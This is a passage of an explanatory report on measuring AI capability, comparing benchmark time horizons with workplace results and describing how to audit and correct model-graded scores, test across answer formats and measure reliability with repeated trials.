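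In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The 46% figure measures unassisted work, so it excludes tasks that an agent could finish after one clarifying remark. A manager willing to make that remark would find the agents more useful than the figure suggests.

### Naam's comparison of horizons

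In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam used the internal data to challenge the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam argues that evaluators who rely on mechanical grading end up choosing "cut and dry" tasks and so overestimate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared horizons at 80% success because an employer usually needs better than even odds of success.

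Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to a METR-style horizon. Naam then compared these horizons with workplace horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that forecasts very rapid progress, gave ratios of 111 and 114. Faisal puts the internal 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

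The table below gives a rough check based on OpenAI's published figures. The check uses the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

| Rough estimate from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

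The October estimate at 80% agrees with Faisal's figure of 16 minutes. But two points are a weak basis for a curve, and only the October estimate at 50% lies within the range of tasks that OpenAI's figures cover. The other estimates depend on the same curve holding for much shorter tasks.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October estimate at 50%, a much smaller ratio than Naam's 33 or 41. (This comparison sets METR's best public result against whatever models OpenAI's researchers were using, so it isn't exact either.)

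### Objections to the ratio

Naam responds to three criticisms of the comparison: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The doubt about ECI has some merit, because Naam's benchmark horizons come from a conversion rather than from direct measurement by METR. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's November update found a 50% horizon of about the same length. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the conversion seems to overestimate horizons even for checkable tasks, unless METR's new tasks are unusually hard for their length. If it does, part of the ratio comes from extrapolation rather than from the messiness of real work.

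The ratio also depends on which models are compared. The 26.7-hour figure is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, roughly four times the ratios Naam found when matching models. Much of that difference presumably comes from comparing one company's best model with another company's internal horizon. The gap might be smaller at Anthropic if its models do better on real work, but Anthropic has not released comparable data. The Rundown AI reports a different Anthropic measure, the share of AI research and development that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" there means completing most of a task under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't settle whether Anthropic's gap is smaller.

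Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose the hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon moves to a workplace where 15% of requests are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must now complete 94% of the feasible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from about 61 minutes to 15, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to 2 hours 49 minutes. If 20% or more of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so an agent's benchmark and workplace horizons would differ even if it were equally able in both places.

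METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR's timings come from people who are new to the project, and METR believes these timings overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. A repair that takes a contractor two hours might take the engineer who wrote the code 20 minutes. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for its own experienced researchers, the same task would be recorded as much shorter in OpenAI's data, and the gap between the horizons would overstate the gap in ability.

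Finally, both internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts how hard it is for AI. In that range, a small change in an agent's reliability can make its horizon several times longer or shorter. Nguyen and Fithian studied METR's tasks, however, and the relationship may differ for requests inside a company.

The gap remains despite these objections. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours doesn't depend on ECI or on anything below 30 minutes, and it is far lower than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Naam is right that benchmark horizons do not carry over to the workplace. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it mixes the effect of selecting checkable tasks with the effects of extrapolation, impossible requests and two different ways of measuring human time.

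### Todd's case for rapid progress on judgment

Some people conclude from results like these that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and coding while strategy, taste and creativity hold back its progress on everything else. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check and is catching up quickly.

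Todd's best evidence comes from tests that experts score. One of these, LMCA, contains over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and a model rate each argument, and the test compares their ratings. Models have improved steadily on it for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Redwood Research, the non-profit that created LMCA, also asked models to comment on research notes about AI alignment and had people grade the comments, with similar results.

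Another benchmark is meant to measure "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments. The model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well another model performs after further training. A model with better taste gets the same improvement with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

The pattern extends to professional and creative work. Harvey LAB sets realistic legal tasks for agents. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. On Text Arena, where people compare creative writing by different models side by side, the best models have improved steadily. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI writing to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

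Todd also explains why progress should continue. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so developers can use existing techniques to train models on slower or less reliable feedback, though this takes longer. Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to other tasks. Progress could be faster still if researchers discover more efficient learning algorithms, and finding them is probably a checkable task. Todd accepts that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are still improving fast.

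This is strong evidence against the idea that judgment has stalled. If progress depended entirely on automatic checking, scores on LMCA should have barely moved. The tests are weaker evidence that models will soon do the work itself. Rating an argument is easier than thinking of a good one. On METR's design task, where models had to produce something new, the staff found nothing they could use. The test of research taste scores results that a computer can measure within the experiment, so it covers choices with quick feedback but not the decision about which problem to work on for the next five years.

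Todd's economic evidence is harder to interpret. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than 25% AI-generated account for about 10% of book revenue. Both figures show that people will pay for the output. But price and convenience affect sales as much as quality does, and a firm may buy legal software mainly for its routine documents.

### Level, growth and training

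Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse, but each has different implications for how to read a benchmark score. The first is that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check. The second is that it is improving more slowly at them. The third is that training on checkable tasks caused the difference.

The invented job from the start of the section illustrates the difference between level and growth. Suppose a year later the system succeeds at 95% of the checkable work and 50% of the rest. Its overall success rate is then 68%, so the benchmark is still 27 points too high. An evaluator who knew about the gap could subtract the same 27 points each year. But if success on the rest had risen only to 40%, the overall rate would be 62% and the benchmark would be 33 points too high, so last year's correction would be too small.

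There is good evidence of a gap in AI's level of performance between tasks with checkable answers and other real work. METR found it with tasks designed to require judgment, and OpenAI found it in requests from its own staff. These sources have different weaknesses, so a single flaw in method is unlikely to explain both results.

The evidence on growth is mixed. By the rough estimate above, OpenAI's 50% horizon on real tasks doubled in about 5 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's on its own tasks. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 5-fold in a year on real tasks and about 10-fold on METR's, so the ratio between the two would nearly double. At 80% success, the estimated growth on real tasks was far slower, which supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Changes in delegation could have distorted either estimate for real tasks.

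Naam and Todd may therefore both be largely right. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled every 5 months, it would take about 18 months to grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to METR's 27 hours. That is close to Todd's "couple of years", even though METR's horizon is about 12 times as long today and the ratio could be higher by then. An employer who wants 80% reliability might have to wait much longer.

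Nobody can yet compare growth on LMCA or creative writing with growth in time horizons, because the scores have no common unit. A model's ratings can move halfway towards the experts' in a year, but this doesn't translate into a number of doublings of the time horizon. Better data on checkable and uncheckable versions of the same kind of task would help more than another trend line.

The claim about training is plausible but has the least direct support. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers had deliberately trained models to improve. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks with answers that are harder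 to check.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, even though a program can score it too. The benchmark is a set of machine learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on that setup. If so, what developers choose to train on matters more than whether a task is checkable. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

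Other causes could produce the same gap. Real requests often leave out context that a colleague would know, and a model without that context might fail however developers trained it. Tasks that need judgment may also be harder. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and one without, and test both copies on benchmarks and on work that experts score. If the training raised both scores but widened the gap between them, Todd would be right that skills carry over, as would critics who say that benchmarks increasingly overstate those skills.

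## Designing evaluations that do not depend on one convenient output

Evaluation designers can build better tests without waiting for such an experiment. They can state the capability claim, list the outputs that would count for and against it, and choose at least two that fail in different ways. They can also audit the grader and report enough detail for readers to check the result.

### The claim and the outputs that bear on it

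In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend first defining precisely what the test should measure, including what it leaves out. Of the articles they reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. When a concept is disputed, it helps to state what does not count. For example, a definition of reasoning could exclude repeating a memorised answer.

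A claim also needs conditions and a success rate. "The model can calculate drug doses" is too vague to test. A testable version is "given a child's weight and a prescription in ordinary clinical English, the model states the right dose at least 95% of the time without a calculator". The table lists some outputs that could be evidence for or against this hypothetical claim.

| Output | Supports the claim if the model | Counts against it if the model | Likely error in the score |
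|---|---|---|---|
| A letter from four options | Picks the right dose | Picks a wrong dose | Too high, because some options are absurd doses |
| A dose at the end of a written reply | States the right amount | States a wrong amount | Too low, because a program may misread the units |
| Doses for one child at two weights | Changes the dose correctly | Repeats the same dose | Too low, because one slip fails the pair |
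| A reply to a prescription with no weight | Asks for the weight | Invents a weight | Too high, because a model that always asks would pass |

The letter and the written dose make a good pair because when one overstates the model's success rate, the other usually understates it. If the model scores 88% on letters and 84% on written doses, its true success rate is probably close to both. If it scores 88% and 55%, the designer should find out why before publishing either number. Comparing two multiple-choice tests would not expose such a problem, and no pair of tests will reveal a mistake in a shared answer key.

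Bean and colleagues also suggest measuring unrelated skills separately and allowing retries when a reply breaks the format. Here, the designer could give the model the right dose and ask it only to write that dose in the required form. A model that fails at this 10% of the time is losing some credit for formatting rather than arithmetic. The questions should come from a defined set of relevant tasks, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling for any of their content. A random sample of a hospital's prescriptions would include awkward abbreviations that someone writing questions might avoid.

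### Two abilities in two formats

Comparing two outputs shows whether the format matters for one ability. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more complete design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure every trait with every method and then correlate each pair of measurements. With language models, the traits are abilities, the methods can be answer formats, and a correlation describes how similarly two tests rank the same models.

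The table gives invented correlations between four tests. Chemistry and logic each have one test with answer letters and one with written answers. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Pair of tests | What they share | If scores mostly reflect ability | If scores mostly reflect format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry letters, chemistry writing | Ability | 0.80 | 0.35 |
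| Logic letters, logic writing | Ability | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry letters, logic letters | Format | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Chemistry writing, logic writing | Format | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Chemistry letters, logic writing | Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry writing, logic letters | Neither | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the tests measure what their names suggest, scores on the two chemistry tests should correlate despite the different formats, and more strongly than scores on a chemistry test and a logic test in the same format. In the last column, a model's rank depends more on whether the test is multiple-choice or written than on its subject. Someone who ran only the two multiple-choice tests would find a correlation of 0.80 and might conclude that chemistry and logic draw on a common reasoning ability.

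### Correlations across 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as refusing harmful requests, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their creators said they measured. Existing benchmarks don't cover every concept in every format, so concept and format are harder to separate than in Campbell and Fiske's design.

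Answer format caused problems before the main analysis. On four benchmarks that compare free-text answers with a stored label, the model rankings correlated at only 0.25 with those from Stanford's HELM, which included worked examples in its prompts. On ten other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.74. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results. Desai and colleagues dropped the four free-text benchmarks and four others that no longer separated the models, then analysed the remaining 48.

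In one study of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the study grouped formats only by whether a language model acted as judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by a language model.

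Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were also hard to tell apart. A statistical model that assigned each AI model a single ability predicted its answers almost as well as one that assigned it separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning. Either the benchmarks measure the same thing, or the two abilities tend to improve together as developers build better models. The analysis did not control for general ability, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

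The same method can show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model can get such questions wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

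### Latent factors and model size

Factor analysis tries to recover the abilities behind a whole set of scores. In its simplest form, a model's scores x satisfy

x = Lf + e

where f lists the model's levels of a few hidden abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each test, and e is error.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. The standard version produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for model size, and proposes a version in which size predicts the abilities and the abilities predict the scores through an S-shaped curve.

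This version had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. One had the most influence on simple counting and parsing, another on tasks that need common sense or the ability to recognize sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require tracking changes over several steps.

However, including model size does not seem to explain why the dominant factor split, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size found a similar structure, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

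The tasks all use multiple-choice scoring, so these factors can't distinguish a shared ability from the shared format. Skill at choosing among options could contribute to every factor. To separate ability from format, researchers would need to measure the same abilities in several formats, as in Campbell and Fiske's design.

### Auditing and correcting a score

Comparing outputs can reveal that a score is wrong, but correcting it requires the grader's error rates. To estimate them, an evaluator draws a random sample of a model's outputs, hides the grader's verdicts, and has people who know the subject mark each output right or wrong. This gives f and g, the grader's pass rates for right and wrong outputs, and rearranging the earlier formula for the score S then gives the true success rate:

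c = (S − g)/(f − g)

The weaker of the two hypothetical models at the start of the report had S = 0.574, f = 0.98 and g = 0.40, so c = 0.174/0.58 = 0.30. The stronger model had S = 0.548, f = 0.90 and g = 0.02, so c = 0.528/0.88 = 0.60. The corrected values rank the stronger model first, even though its S was lower.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders and adds a confidence interval, since the audit introduces uncertainty.

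Suppose people mark 200 outputs from each hypothetical model, and the grader scores so many others that chance variation in S is negligible. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. Without the grader, the share of the 200 that people marked right would have margins of about 7 and 6 points. The grader therefore narrows the margin for the stronger model but widens it for the weaker one, because it passes so many of the weaker model's failures.

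Lee and colleagues also work out when a correction is worthwhile. A grader that recognises right and wrong outputs equally well must be correct at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than the human marks alone. They tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

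Extra marking should go where the uncertainty is largest. For the weaker hypothetical model, nearly all the uncertainty comes from g, so marking more wrong outputs would help, while marking more right ones would hardly matter. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten right and ten wrong outputs to decide how to divide the rest of the marking.

### Error rates for each model

The difference f − g, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well a grader separates right outputs from wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies errors. For the weaker hypothetical model, J is 0.58, and a 2-point error in g moves the corrected score from 30% to about 28% or 32%. A grader that passes 60% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones would give the same model a score of 0.53, which also corrects to 30%. But its J is only 0.10, so a 2-point error in g moves the corrected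 score to about 13% or 42%.

Estimates of f and g from one model's outputs can be badly wrong for another's, so it is risky to reuse them to save the expense of marking by hand. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language model Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

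| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much larger and strongly supported the wrong winner. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, an alternative correction, starts from the share of audited answers that people marked right. It then adjusts this share by comparing the grader's scores on the unaudited and audited answers, giving a poor grader less weight. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the lead.

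A warning sign like Gemma's J does not always appear. On mathematics questions, J was moderate for both models, with no statistically significant difference in J between them. The two models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

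### Expert judgment and model graders

The correction treats human marks as the truth, but people are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites computing education research by Messer and colleagues, in which 28 graders used the same rubric (a list of marking criteria). Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when regrading their own work. An evaluator should therefore have two people independently mark at least part of an audit sample and report how often they agree. If they often disagree, the criteria probably need rewriting before it is worth calculating a correction.

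Agreement matters even more for professional work, which rarely has a single right answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The recorded output is what a client or manager would receive, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. For 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by a professional. The best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

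When two experts judged the same work, they agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. A grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Picking winners by coin flip would give 50% agreement, so the grader's agreement with the experts was about three-quarters as far above chance as the experts' agreement with each other.

The grader's average agreement with experts hides a bias. It agreed with them less about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other research showing that models often favour their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least dependable for comparing strong models, where small differences matter most. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access.

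Style can also influence people. The experts may have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Experts preferred GPT-5's output 5 percentage points more often when a general prompt told it to check its work and formatting. Clients care about layout, so a preference for tidy work is not simply a bias. An overall preference can't show whether a model won on substance or appearance, but a rubric with separate marks for each could.

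Lee and colleagues also mention that length and style may influence model graders. A designer can test for this effect of length by having the grader mark the same answer twice, once as written and once padded with accurate but unnecessary sentences. If the padding raises the mark, wordy models will get more undeserved credit than concise ones, which is another reason to audit each model separately. The designer can also check how strict a grader is by giving it work that professionals have already accepted, as METR did with the human patches.

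GDPval covers much work that a program can't grade, but each prompt supplies the full context and the model can't ask questions. It therefore doesn't test how well a model can find out what a client wants, which is often a large part of the job.

### Repeated trials and question variants

An accurate score for one attempt at each question may still hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

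The main measure is the probability that a model would be right on 16 attempts, four at each question in a family. If a model answered a question correctly k times out of six, the probability that four of those attempts, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(k,4)/C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and misses the fourth once. It has answered 23 of 24 attempts correctly, or 96%, but its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%.

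| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Some drop is inevitable, as with the long puzzles. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost reliability came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

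Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, so repeating the original questions would have missed much of the problem. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting all four attempts at the same question right, but only an 80.5% chance of getting all 16 right across a family.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed, so these scores don't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they did not attempt the variants or repeat any question, so the scores also don't show that people are more consistent than models.

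A language model graded the answers. Another model then reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged about 3% of them to be possibly right. This suggests few false negatives, but a review of failures can't find false positives.

### What to report

Only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others on a similar topic, and 32.4% compared models with people. A reader who sees only a percentage is unlikely to notice that it depends on the format. Evaluators should therefore report the scores from different outputs separately. If the model in the drug example scored 88% on letters and 55% on written doses, the average of 71.5% would hide the 33-point gap.

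Fiedler recommends that reports of model-graded scores state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many outputs people marked, and whether the models shared one set of error rates. These reports should also give f, g and J with confidence intervals, and explain which chance variation the intervals cover. An interval that reflects only the choice of test questions will be too narrow if the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates from a small audit.

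Evaluations should report missing answers separately. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions are harmless, but they also report how this choice affects the results. It lowered the reliability score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. A reader who wants to assess the model's capability separately from its refusals can use the higher figure.

### Checks for a small budget

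Some of these methods take a lot of expert time. For each model, GDPval required nine expert comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total, and each took over an hour on average. Marking 100 short answers at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, which makes it a better starting point for a small team.

The simplest audit takes 50 outputs that the grader passed and 50 that it failed, chosen at random from one model's results. The true success rate is then approximately

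c = S × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − S) × (share of failures that are right)

For the weaker hypothetical model, about 26 of the 50 passes and 1 of the 50 failures would actually be correct. The estimated success rate is 0.574 × 0.52 + 0.426 × 0.02 = 0.31, close to the true 0.30, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The shares 0.52 and 0.02 depend on how often the model succeeds, so an evaluator can't reuse them for another model or other questions. But the audit would easily detect the errors of 20 to 30 points that answer extraction sometimes causes.

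The next priority is to collect a second kind of output, which need not cover the whole test. An evaluator could remove the options from 100 multiple-choice questions or have the model restate its answers in a few characters. For agents, evaluators can read the transcripts of some successes and some failures for a similar purpose. If the audit shows that the grader misreads answers, a better one may need little computing power. The small classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

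Evaluators should add repeated trials next if people will rely on the model without checking its work. Running 50 questions, plus one variant of each, four times takes 400 attempts, which is practical for short answers but may not be for agent tasks that last hours.

Correlations between tests are less useful to a team with only a few models. With three models, two unrelated tests will rank them the same way one time in six by chance. But Desai and colleagues have released their scores, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

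None of these checks can reveal that a test leaves out important work, so evaluators should spend part of even a small budget on tasks that no program can grade. In the first version of the invented job, suppose an expert grades 30 tasks chosen at random from the 60% that no program can grade, and the model succeeds at 15. The estimate for the whole job is again 62%, now with a margin of error of about 11 points. This is imprecise, but it rules out the 80% that the gradable tasks alone would suggest, which running more of those tasks could not do.
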